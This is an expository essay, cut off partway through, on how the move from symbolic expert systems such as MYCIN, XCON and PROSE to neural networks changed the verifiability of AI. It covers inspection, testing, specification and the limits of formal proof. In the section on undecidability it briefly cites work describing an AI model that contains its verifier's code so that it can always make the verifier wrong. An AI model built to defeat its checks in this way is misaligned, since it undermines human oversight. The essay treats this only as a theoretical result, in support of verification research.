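# The move from symbolic AI to neural networks and its effect on verifiability

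## Symbolic AI, neural networks and the meaning of verification

In symbolic AI, people write down knowledge as explicit rules, logic and named concepts, and a program draws conclusions from them. This approach dominated artificial intelligence until roughly the end of the 1980s. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Today's chatbots, image recognisers and coding agents are neural networks. The field moved to neural networks mostly because they could do things that nobody knew how to write rules for.

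The change matters to people who work on AI safety because it altered what they can inspect when they check a system. A rule is a sentence that a specialist can read and dispute, whereas a weight is a number such as 0.9. AI may well have become harder to check, but there are several kinds of checking, and the change did not make them all harder to the same degree.

### One rule in MYCIN

MYCIN was a program that researchers at Stanford built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious bacterial infections. It is the textbook example of an expert system, a symbolic program that applies a specialist's knowledge, stored as if-then rules. Its set of rules, called the rule base, grew to about 500, according to van Melle in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*. A separate piece of code, the inference engine, picks which rules to try by working backwards from a goal. To find out which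 organism a patient has, it fetches every rule that draws a conclusion about an organism's identity and checks each rule's conditions. A condition with no known answer becomes a new goal, and the search repeats for that goal. When there are no more rules to try, the program prints a question for the doctor.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which a doctor questions the program's reasoning. When the program asks in question 15 whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, the doctor types WHY instead of answering. The program prints rule 037 and shows that three of its conditions are already met: the organism is gram-negative (a result from a standard laboratory dye test), rod-shaped, and facultative, meaning it grows with or without oxygen. If the patient also did *not* catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives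 strong evidence, rated .8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. A second WHY brings up rule 003, which uses the family to narrow down the species. The doctor then types HOW to find out where "facultative" came from, and the program cites rule 027, which had assigned .8 to facultative and .2 to anaerobic. When the doctor types HOW about the dye test, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

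The ratings are certainty factors, numbers between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982) describes the arithmetic. The program takes the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions and, if it is above 0.2, multiplies it by the rule's rating. Otherwise it ignores the rule. Suppose the doctor is sure about the dye test and the shape, and answers that the infection definitely did not start in hospital. The four conditions then have certainties of 1, 1, .8 and 1. Multiplying the lowest, .8, by the rule's rating of .8 gives .64, so MYCIN would record the family with certainty .64. If two rules support the same conclusion, their ratings combine into a higher one that never exceeds 1. In an example from UT Austin's *Summary of CF Computations*, .5 and .6 combine to .5 + .6 × (1 − .5) = .8.

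People wrote the entire rule base, and none of it was derived automatically from patient records. A specialist would state a piece of medical knowledge in English and a programmer would turn it into code. A physician also chose the .8. Readability was a major reason for using rules. According to *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form*, the team first tried a web of labelled links between concepts and gave it up, partly because the collaborating doctors could "examine and critique the rules without difficulty". The team later attached authors' names and literature references to rules, so that a reader who doubted a rule would know whom to question.

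MYCIN's explanations had two gaps. Its builders first wrote the step that chose the drugs as ordinary program code, and the explanation commands could not justify that step as they justified a diagnosis. (Clancey later rewrote it so that they could.) The trace also does not explain the rules themselves. It shows that rule 037 contributed .64 and where each condition came from, but not why the physician chose .8 rather than .6. Clancey had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but more than a decade later he decided that the label should have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

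### One artificial neuron

A neural network is built from units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a number called the bias, and applies a simple function to the total. *Neural Networks*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2024), gives an example with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, which add up to 0.87 with the bias. The unit then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Its output is 0.70, which in a network becomes one of the inputs to units in the next layer.

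Typing HOW at this unit would produce a complete answer: 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.5, passed through the sigmoid. But nothing in that answer would correspond to "the organism is rod-shaped". For this reason, Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, object to calling deep networks black boxes. Researchers understand the mathematics and can look at every number, but they have difficulty connecting millions or billions of numbers to concepts that people care about.

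When there are few enough numbers, a reader can work out what they mean. Jurafsky and Martin also describe a unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 that outputs 1 when its total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If its inputs are always 0 or 1, it outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes the logical AND that also joins the conditions of a rule. They point out that infinitely many other weights would do the same job, so even here the meaning is not obvious from the numbers at a glance.

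Jurafsky and Martin chose those weights by hand, but in practice an algorithm called backpropagation finds them. It runs an example through the network, measures the error in the output, passes an error signal back through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats these steps many times. People choose the arrangement of the units, the data and the learning procedure, but not the weights or what any unit in the middle of the network should stand for.

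### What checking involves

Systems engineering distinguishes between specification, verification and validation. A specification is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do. Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification and the finished system are what users need. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) uses the traditional questions "did I build the system right?" for verification and "did I build the right system?" for validation.

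Suppose a hospital requires that MYCIN never recommend a drug to which the patient has a recorded allergy. That requirement is a narrow specification. Showing that no consultation can end in such a recommendation would be verification. Noticing that the requirement omits patients with failing kidneys, who need different doses, would be validation. A program could pass verification and still harm those patients. Verifiability is how far people can check a system. Writers on AI use the word loosely, as Rudner and Toner complain, and much of the disagreement over whether neural networks are "less verifiable" comes from not saying which kind of checking is meant.

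Engineers have long divided checking by method. NASA, for example, uses test, analysis, inspection and demonstration to confirm that hardware and software meet their requirements. For AI, a slightly different division is more useful: inspection, testing, formal proof, and having a specification to check against.

Inspection means reading a system's parts and judging whether they are right. A specialist in infectious disease can read rule 037 and say that .8 is too high. Nobody can judge the weight 0.9 in this way without first finding out what its input represents. Interpretability research tries to find this out as part of explaining what a network's internal parts compute. Inspection is also limited in expert systems. Specialists wrote every rule in MYCIN, but its advice comes from chains of rules, which nobody wrote out in full.

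Testing means running the system on cases and comparing the results with the right answers. It doesn't require looking inside the system, so it works the same way on a rule base and a neural network. For both, it reveals faults only in the cases that somebody thought to include.

A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that a system meets a specification on every allowed input. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) divides the task into three parts: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property to be proved, Φ. A verification tool takes all three and returns yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. The AND unit can be checked by hand. Here S is the unit, E states that each input is 0 or 1, and Φ states that the output is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1. The four possible inputs give totals of −1,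 0, 0 and 1 and outputs of 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the answer is yes. If E instead allows any input between 0 and 1, the inputs 0.6 and 0.6 give a total of 0.2, and the unit outputs 1 although neither input is 1, so Φ fails. The first proof holds only for the environment specified in E, and the same limit applies to a proof about a self-driving car or a hospital system.

A specification is in a sense a precondition for the other routes, since without one there is nothing to prove, and testing has only a list of examples with agreed answers. It deserves separate treatment because it can be missing when everything else is in order. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a car module that distinguishes humans from other objects. There is no definition of a human in terms of pixels, so the module would lack an exact specification whether it was a neural network or a set of hand-written rules. They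 suggest specifying the whole car, for instance by requiring it to keep a minimum distance from any object while moving, and leaving the learned part without an exact specification. MYCIN was not much better off. The requirements its builders published included that the program be useful, easy to learn and able to explain its advice. These are sensible aims for validation, but nobody could prove a theorem about them.

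### Decades, and methods in between

Work on DENDRAL, an early program that applied specialist knowledge to chemistry, began in the mid-1960s. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the MYCIN team wrote its first grant application in October 1973, and the phrase "expert system" came into general use only around 1975. Expert systems were commercialised in the 1980s, when Stefik and colleagues could already describe R1, later known as XCON, which used about 800 rules to configure computers for Digital Equipment Corporation. Statistical methods, which estimate their numerical values from data, spread through much of AI in the 1990s. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, took off after 2012, when a deep network won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. For language, Whitney's (2026) lecture outline in *NN Review* starts with models that linguists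 built by hand, followed by statistical models from the 1980s, neural models in the 2000s and 2010s, the Transformer (the network design behind current chatbots) in 2017, and large language models in 2018. Large language models first learn to predict text, which is called pretraining, and further training then teaches them to follow instructions.

Neural networks and symbolic AI developed side by side for decades before neural networks became dominant. Jurafsky and Martin trace neural networks to a 1943 paper by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, whose simplified neuron could be described in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single unit cannot compute "one or the other but not both", which a two-layer network can compute easily.

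Statistical models fall between symbolic systems and neural networks in how much a person specifies. Rudner and Toner give the example of a linear model that predicts a salary from age and years of schooling. A person picks the two variables, the model learns a weight for each from data, and anyone can see from the weights which variable counts for more. Logistic regression, for years a standard tool in language processing, worked similarly but with long lists of features that specialists designed by hand. Jurafsky and Martin describe a neural network with one hidden layer as logistic regression run on features that the network has learned. The author of a MYCIN rule wrote both its conditions and its numbers. The builder of a statistical model chose the features and fitted the numbers to data, whereas a neural network learns both in training.

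People who call the move from symbolic AI to neural networks a discontinuity are therefore describing how large the change was more than how fast it happened. A system built from rules like rule 037 is very different from one with a billion weights, but the field moved from one to the other in steps over some forty years, and researchers could see at each step what they were giving up. A later change of method may not be so gradual.

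### The argument from the earlier change

The safety argument that draws on this history is fairly modest. Researchers and companies adopt a method because it works, and its effect on checking is a by-product. When neural networks displaced hand-written rules, people lost parts they could read and, for many tasks, any realistic prospect of a proof. A more recent change is often said to have helped. The field turned from reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, towards language models, which start from human writing. Some people concerned with safety count this as luck, and one good by-product does not guarantee that the next will be good. A single real case of loss is enough to show that nothing in the way the field chooses its methods protects checkability, so the argument does not require that expert systems were safe or that checking AI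 tends to get harder over time.

Many people have thought that the move from symbolic AI to neural networks made systems harder to verify. In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, summarised what he called a common view in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*. On this view, testing from outside gives some confidence in any system, and a system that people can read can also be checked in other ways. Logic-based systems are typically easier to read than statistical ones, but unfortunately many of the most useful methods are among the least readable.

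Muehlhauser quoted Blay Whitby, who had written in 1996 that the safety problems of older symbolic programs "are as nothing compared to" those of neural networks and of programs produced by simulated evolution, which people can test but not fully understand. He also quoted Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who drew the distinction differently. They thought it might be nearly impossible to find out why a complicated neural network made a given judgement, but that decision trees (learned sequences of yes-or-no questions) and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how probabilities depend on one another) were much easier for a programmer to inspect. Both of those methods can learn from data, so on this view only one kind of learning made programs hard to inspect.

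Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, drew the contrast more sharply in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A food delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed that in, Amodei wrote, but when a generative AI system summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose one word over another. Borrowing a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, he describes such systems as "grown more than they are built". People set the conditions of growth but do not design the mechanism that appears. Amodei's comparison is with ordinary software, though, and an expert system is not quite that. Somebody programmed in rule 037, but it is more doubtful that anybody programmed in the result of a long consultation.

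Margaret Boden gave a related warning as early as 1977, in another passage that Muehlhauser quoted. She asked that AI programs be "intelligible and explicit", so that what they were doing was not buried in the code. Most AI programs of the time were symbolic, so evidently writing a program by hand did not make it clear. The doctors who asked MYCIN to justify its choice of drug found the same.

Muehlhauser did not treat the common view as settled, and ended with three open questions, one of them about scale. A logical system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he asked whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each. One can at least query the network for the probability of a claim, which is not always possible with the rules. MYCIN and R1 had only hundreds of rules, so their clarity is weak evidence about a rule base big enough to do what a language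 model does.

Another question is whether labels such as "logic-based" mark the right distinction, since a logical system and a Bayesian network can both express a probabilistic model of the world. The labels do not neatly fit MYCIN, a symbolic program that used numerical certainty factors, or the AND unit, which uses weights to compute a logical function.

The last question is how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands needed more than the rules. Scott and colleagues describe a record of every goal the program had pursued, every rule it had tried and why each failed rule had failed, along with templates for turning code into English. The templates were feasible only because the programmers had built all the rules from a library of 60 standard parts. Without that work, a doctor who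 typed WHY would have had a list of 500 fragments of LISP, the underlying programming language. Part of the difference between rule 037 and the weight 0.9 may be that somebody spent years building a way to look at the rule.

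## Expert systems in practice: case histories and surveys

A readable rule is easier to check only if someone who can recognise a fault reads it looking for one. A few teams published accounts of how they checked their expert systems, and in a survey in about 1991 the developers of working systems reported what they had done. Almost all of this evidence comes from people who built the programs, so it is probably biased in their favour.

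### MYCIN against the doctors

MYCIN's builders tested its advice three times. In the first study, which Edward Shortliffe reported in his 1974 dissertation, five infectious-disease physicians at Stanford judged the advice on 15 patients, and the program's approval rating was just under 75%. The team then improved the rules, but a second study with ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford, again gave a rating of about 75%. The team had wanted 90% before letting doctors use the program, and *The Problem of Evaluation* admits that they were discouraged. But the judges in both studies knew they were marking a computer, and one objected that it lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". Also, nobody knew what a good human specialist would have scored.

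The third study dealt with both problems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes how a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases of meningitis, an infection of the lining of the brain, from the files of a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a trainee doctor and a medical student each prescribed drugs from the same written summaries. The team added the treatment that the county doctors had given, which made ten prescriptions for each patient. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions in random order and in a standard format, without knowing that a program had written any of them. Each judge marked each prescription as equivalent to his own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

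| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases where at least five judges accepted it (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| County doctors | 46 | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 | 5 | 0 |
| Trainee doctor | 36 | 3 | 1 |
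| Specialist 5 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, with 65%, and never missed a treatable infection. The county doctors missed none either, but in six cases they had prescribed two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and ten cases are too few to show that it was better. Yu and colleagues claimed only that it compared favourably.

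The judges were an unreliable standard. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reanalyzed the data and found that two judges disagreed about whether a prescription was acceptable about 40% of the time. Fifteen times a judge rejected a prescription that matched his own, perhaps because the dose was different. When Letsinger scored the judges' own prescriptions in the same way, they averaged about 70%. So 65% was close to the best score anyone could expect, and the 90% target was unrealistic.

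The readable rules contributed hardly anything to this result, since the judges saw only prescriptions. There was also no medical specification to check MYCIN against. The team considered scoring it against the bacteria that the laboratory eventually found, or against whether the patient recovered, but rejected both because even specialists can fail to expect a rare organism and patients sometimes die under the best treatment. Instead, they counted MYCIN as correct when it agreed with specialists, even if the specialists all turned out to be wrong.

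Because MYCIN's rules were written out, it was also easy to test how much the certainty factors mattered. Clancey and Cooper varied them over a wide range and found that MYCIN's decisions on the meningitis cases hardly changed. Apparently the exact numbers the physicians had chosen seldom mattered, and the content of the rules mattered more.

Few other expert systems went through anything like this. *The Problem of Evaluation* names PROSPECTOR as the only other main example of a formal test of a program's advice, and adds that essentially nobody had formally assessed whether an expert system was acceptable to its intended users. Cohen and Howe (1988), in *How Evaluation Guides AI Research*, complained that AI researchers rarely published evaluations of how their programs performed. Developers would normally have reworked or quietly dropped a program that did badly in its informal trials,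 so the published cases are probably the better ones.

### Rules without reasons

MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands grew out of a debugging command called RULE, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. Shortliffe had added RULE to display, in LISP, the rule that had prompted the program's latest question. People at the team's weekly meetings pointed out that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor, and this led to the system that translated rules into English.

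Commands such as WHY could not justify MYCIN's rules, a limitation Clancey encountered when he built GUIDON, a program that used those rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under eight. Doctors avoid giving the drug to young children because it binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule base contains neither fact. A student who typed WHY would get only the rule back, and would have to ask a doctor whether it was justified.

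Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were evidently not describing steps they took in practice. Experts skip steps that come out the same way every time. So the collaborating doctors who could criticise MYCIN's rules "without difficulty" were drawing on knowledge that the program did not contain, and anyone else would have been much less able to check the rules.

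The missing reasons also matter because a doctor who knows what a rule is for can decide when to break it, which MYCIN could not do. For example, a child with a life-threatening infection may need tetracycline even though it stains teeth. Clancey also mentions an outbreak in the San Francisco Bay Area of a meningitis that people normally caught by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried the organism to the patients. No rule covered this, but a specialist who understood how the infection spreads could still make sense of it.

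Even a reader who knew the medicine could not see some of what MYCIN's rules did. One rule raised the likelihood of certain bacteria if a patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition came first, and its only purpose was to keep the program from asking whether a small child drinks. In other cases, the order of MYCIN's questions depended on the order in which people had typed in the rules, so the true reason for asking one question first was often just a rule number. Clancey's group later rebuilt the rule base as a new program, NEOMYCIN, which kept the diagnostic strategy and the groupings of diseases separate from the individual rules. Untangling the old rules took many hours of work with the people who had written them.

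Builders of expert systems could have stored the reasons behind an expert's tactics, but they left them out partly so that programs would finish in time. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) describe programs that reasoned in very small steps. They say these programs were usually too slow for large practical problems and that only researchers used them. Most practical systems represented an expert's knowledge explicitly but relied on ready-made tactics rather than first principles.

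Clancey (1993) later went further in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, arguing that whether a way of representing knowledge is a "glass box" depends on how the design fits the practices of the people who use it. That seems right about the tetracycline rule, which is clear to a paediatrician but baffled Clancey for months.

### XCON and the cost of change

Unlike MYCIN, which was a research program, XCON (originally R1) was used in a factory. McDermott's *The Formative Years* explains that the program took a customer's order for a VAX computer, worked out what to add or replace to make it complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together. Digital's manufacturing staff used it regularly from January 1980. Its output was easier to check than MYCIN's because engineers can usually establish whether a set of parts makes a working machine.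 The university lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon* credit it with 80,000 orders by 1986 and an accuracy of 95–98%, but do not state who measured the accuracy or how.

XCON grew from about 800 rules in 1982 to 6,200 by 1987, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that about half of them changed every year. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it became harder and harder to change. Digital kept bringing out new products and the rules had to be updated to match, so an inspection of the rules would have been about half out of date within a year.

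Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, write that the product knowledge was too complex for any one person to maintain. Digital's team had to divide XCON's rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise. After that, a reader could presumably confirm that one part of XCON was correct, but not that the parts worked together correctly.

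Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting the system in it. Soloway and colleagues, one of whom had worked on XCON for years, assessed how much easier the new version would be to maintain. Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, call the old situation a "nightmare". One cause they give is that usually nothing records what job a rule does in the system as a whole, so a maintainer has trouble telling what would go wrong if it were removed. Their account of XCON relies on Digital's, so it is not independent evidence.

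In December 1985 the Hubble Space Telescope's ground staff began using a rule-based system that turned astronomers' observing proposals into the detailed parameters that the scheduling software needed. Eight months later its main developer handed it over to a colleague who had seen little of it before. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes the difficulties the newcomer faced. For example, one rule records that two exposures could be merged into one, and another deletes that record if the first exposure serves only to find the target. Neither rule mentions the other, but they affect each other because both work on the same stored facts, and the order in which rules run depends on the data. Someone who adds a rule about merging can find plenty of similar rules to copy, but the paper calls working out what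 else the new rule will affect "a formidable problem".

Lindenmayer and colleagues proposed measuring how much the rules in a system could interfere with one another. They would draw an arrow from one rule to another whenever the first could create or remove a fact that the second tests for, then divide the number of arrows by the square of the number of rules. A result of 1 would mean that any rule could interfere with any other, and a low result would mean that most changes have only local effects. XCON's 6,200 rules make about 38 million possible pairs, which gives some idea of how many interactions a reader would have had to rule out. The arrows show only which rules might interact, since the actual interactions depend on the data, and the group had not yet built the tool to draw them.

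Wright and colleagues built PROSE, a program that configured telephone equipment for AT&T, using a language for describing products instead of rules. Some of AT&T's products were changing nearly as fast as Digital's. The language deliberately had no "not" and no true "or", which let the software detect many contradictions as soon as a developer entered a new fact. Product experts attended the code reviews and, with a little help, could understand the code and correct it. Wright and colleagues were praising their own system, but their experience suggests that some of XCON's trouble came from the particular kind of rules Digital had used, and that a symbolic system could regain some checkability if its builders accepted a less expressive language.

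### What developers told NASA

XCON was exceptional. To find out what ordinary projects did, IBM and NASA staff surveyed developers while planning Space Station Freedom, a forerunner of the International Space Station on which they expected to use expert systems heavily. *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program* (Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert; V&V stands for verification and validation) reports answers from 70 people, 93% of them developers. Seven in ten of the systems were in operation. Three-quarters diagnosed problems, mostly in aerospace, and the average system had taken 23 person-months to build.

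No one had written requirements for 52% of the systems. Of the respondents, 39% put their system's accuracy below 90%, and 54% put it below 95%. Most had expected the system to be at least as accurate as the human expert, but 75% thought it was less accurate than they had expected, and 62% thought it was less accurate than the expert. Users were more negative than developers. All the users rated verification and validation as hard, whereas a third of the developers called it easy and 5% called it impossible.

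These are respondents' estimates of their own programs, mostly made without measurements, which may explain the survey's strangest result. Among respondents who had an opinion, 96% considered their expert system at least as reliable as typical conventional software, and 51% considered it more reliable. Perhaps they took reliability to mean that a program seldom crashed, whatever the quality of its advice, or perhaps they thought poorly of conventional software.

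The difficulties developers reported are more informative, since they had less reason to exaggerate those. Of the respondents, 63% had trouble working out how much of the system their tests had covered, and 60% had trouble establishing that the knowledge was correct. Only 10% cited understandability. On the face of it, symbolic AI had delivered the readable systems it promised, but developers still didn't know whether those systems were correct or had been tested enough. The 10% figure also deserves less weight because most respondents were reading their own rules. The Hubble maintainer, who was reading someone else's, had a harder time.

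Developers did make use of the rules' readability. In 59% of the projects the expert checked the knowledge base, and 66% ran tests against expected results. Nobody measured how many faults the experts caught by reading, which would have required an experiment with planted faults. Another 44% reported structural testing, in which testers choose cases that exercise each part of a program. This surprised Kelley and colleagues, who had thought it hard to do with rules, but follow-up interviews showed that it was "a very weak form". Many projects never measured what share of the rules their tests triggered. Developers generally tested each rule in isolation and apparently never tried testing rules in combination, although interactions between rules caused the trouble in large systems.

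Most of the team went on to try to improve matters, and their experience suggests that the technology was not the only cause of these problems. French, Culbert and Hamilton report in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation* that many of the developers who complained about test coverage did not know the existing techniques for measuring it, and that many were specialists in their subject with little programming experience. The team taught a four-day workshop on more than fifty checking techniques, but when they phoned a sample of students some weeks later, most had not yet had a chance to use any.

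So the team worked directly with projects, including a program that watched for failures in the space shuttle's electrical systems. In this group of projects, the flight controller was usually the expert, programmer and user at once. Developers tested the program by running it through simulations, including about ten special cases, and considered testing finished if it passed all of those. They did not hold inspections, in which colleagues read through a program in an organised way, because they thought these took too much money and time. Human-readable rules were supposed to make such checking easy. The team helped draft proper requirements for the shuttle program, but formal testing had not begun when its six to eight months ran out, and it doubted that the developers had kept up the new methods. The team judged its overall results moderately successful at best.

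The survey offers little evidence about large or dangerous systems. Kelley and colleagues note that the programs were mostly isolated tools that ran alongside bigger systems, and that even the largest were small beside shuttle flight software. Careless checking may have been reasonable for a small advisory program with a flight controller watching, and a company building something more critical might have taken more trouble. But small programs are also the easiest to check, and half of these had no written statement of what they should do.

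### Rules compared with ordinary software

From the start, some engineers thought rule-based programs were a step backwards. David Parnas, a software engineer known for his work on dividing programs into modules, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the US government on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against nuclear missiles. His set of essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), explains why he thought nobody could make that software trustworthy, and one essay addresses the hope that AI would help.

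Parnas objected to how people built rule-based programs. Developers studied human experts and wrote down the experts' rules of thumb, which turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. When the program met a case its rules did not handle, the developers added another rule. Parnas argued that this trial and error usually produced a program whose behaviour people understood poorly and could not easily predict, and he trusted such programs even less than badly structured conventional ones. On his view, developers had already given up some verifiability by choosing rules, before neural networks took over.

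He offered this as an experienced engineer's judgement, without measurements. XCON's later history fits the complaint about piling up rules, although XCON kept doing its job. The closest thing to a measurement is a second study by Kelley and colleagues, who examined whether an expert system could meet the space station's checking requirements, all written for conventional software. Merging duplicates left 50 requirements. Of these, 27 applied equally to any software and 7 more needed only existing methods. The other 16 were difficult or impossible for expert systems in particular to satisfy.

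Nine of the 16 came from working habits. Four assumed that a project moves through fixed stages, which expert-system developers did not follow, and five relied on detailed written requirements, which the developers seldom had. Better discipline could have removed some of these but not all. For example, one requirement was to verify the system's quality, but there was no agreed way to measure the quality of an expert system.

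The remaining seven had more to do with the technology. Testers of a conventional program can see the possible routes through the code as branches and count how many they have tried. They can't do this for a rule-based program, because the order of the rules emerges only as it runs. For the same reason, engineers found it difficult to predict how long such a program would take to respond. They also had no clear way to group rules into modules, and so no practical way to trace a requirement to the part of the program that met it. Independent checking was difficult because the builders relied so heavily on their expert to judge what was right that a checker without that expert, or with a different one, might not have been able to do the job. This problem would have been just as bad for a neural network trained on the same expert's decisions.

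O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, reach a milder verdict than Parnas. They find only marginal truth in the common suggestion that expert systems are easy to check because their knowledge is written out. A small rule base may be easier to verify than a large program in a conventional language, but a large one has the same problems as any other large program. They argue that validation can be harder because an expert system is also a model of somebody's judgement. Bug-free code can still encode mistaken judgement, and comparing two pages of tax advice takes far more expertise than comparing two numbers.

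No company seems to have run the comparison that would settle the matter, in which a rule base and a conventional program do the same job under the same checks. Often there was no conventional program to compare. According to the lecture notes on XCON, Digital turned to McDermott only after it had tried and failed to write a conventional program for configuring its computers.

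## What can be proved about rules, programs and networks

Of the ways to check a system, only formal proof has known limits that no amount of effort or computing power can remove. Most of these limits apply equally to neural networks, hand-written programs and rule bases, and the strictest applies to programs, though arguments that neural networks cannot be verified often rely on these limits.

### What no checker can do

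In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behavioural property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover facts about how a program is written. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), which applies the theorem to AI, gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a checker can settle by counting.

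No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would ever recommend tetracycline. If one could, it could also be used to tell whether any program M finishes. A programmer could write a new program that runs M, ignores the result and then recommends tetracycline. The new program would make the recommendation only if M finished, so checking it would reveal whether M finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can work that out in every case. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write another that predicts whether it will itself finish and then does the opposite. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) adapts Turing's argument by describing an AI model that contains the code of the verifier meant to judge it, and so can always make the verifier wrong.

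Both papers conclude that nobody can build a verifier that decides, for every possible AI system, whether it is aligned (roughly, whether it does what people want). This is correct, but Rice's theorem excludes only a checker that handles every program, always answers and is always right. It allows checkers that sometimes answer "don't know" and proofs about particular programs. The programs that defeat checkers are unusual, and an engineer who wants to pass a check can avoid writing them.

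Some rule systems have the same problem. Rules like those in XCON and the Hubble software add and delete stored facts as they run. With unlimited room for facts, such a system can imitate any program. One fact records which step the program has reached, others record the contents of its memory, and each rule gives the change to make for a particular step and particular memory contents. MYCIN, a simpler system, worked through a limited list of questions with a limited set of answers, so in principle a checker could have tried every possible combination of answers.

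### Three rules that conflict

Consider a small rule base:

- If p and q, then r.
- If r, then s.
- If p, then not s.

The user supplies p and q, and the program works out r and s. A checker that compares the rules two at a time, looking for rules with the same conditions and opposite conclusions, finds nothing wrong. The last two rules reach opposite conclusions, but one depends on r and the other on p, and nothing in those two rules shows that r and p can be true together. Yet if a user reports both p and q, the program concludes r, then s, and also not s. Removing any one of the three rules removes the contradiction. Whether it counts as a fault depends on where the program is used, since the contradiction never arises if no real case has both p and q.

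A checker can easily find this conflict by running the rules once with every finding set to true. None of the conditions contains "not", so extra findings can only add conclusions, and any contradiction that arises from some of the findings will also arise from all of them. This shortcut fails once conditions can contain "not", as in MYCIN's rule 037, which requires that the patient did *not* catch the infection in hospital, because setting every finding to true would switch some rules off. The checker may then have to try the combinations one by one, and n yes/no findings have 2^n combinations. At a million combinations a second, 30 findings would take about 18 minutes and 100 findings would take about 40 million billion years. This is probably part of the reason the designers of PROSE, the AT&T configuration program, left "not" and "or" out of their language.

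On most rule bases, good checkers are much faster than trying every combination. But no known method is fast on all of them, and there is good reason to think that none exists, because such a method would also quickly solve any logical puzzle made of clauses such as "a or b or not c". Any such puzzle can be turned into a rule base. For the example clause, separate rules conclude "this clause holds" from a, from b and from not c, and the other clauses get similar rules. Another rule concludes s when all the clauses hold, and a final rule always concludes not s. These rules conflict exactly when some combination of findings solves the puzzle.

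Computer scientists call such puzzles satisfiability problems, the standard example of NP-complete problems. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give fast methods for thousands of others. Programs called SAT solvers still routinely solve very large industrial puzzles, because the ones engineers need to solve are rarely the hardest.

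### Two neurons

Many neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on its total if the total is positive and otherwise outputs 0. It therefore behaves like a switch that is either on or off. A network with two of them might compute

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The output y is 0.6 + 0 for x = 0.6 and 0 + 0.6 for x = −0.6. Suppose someone wants to prove that y is at most 1 when x lies between −1 and 1.

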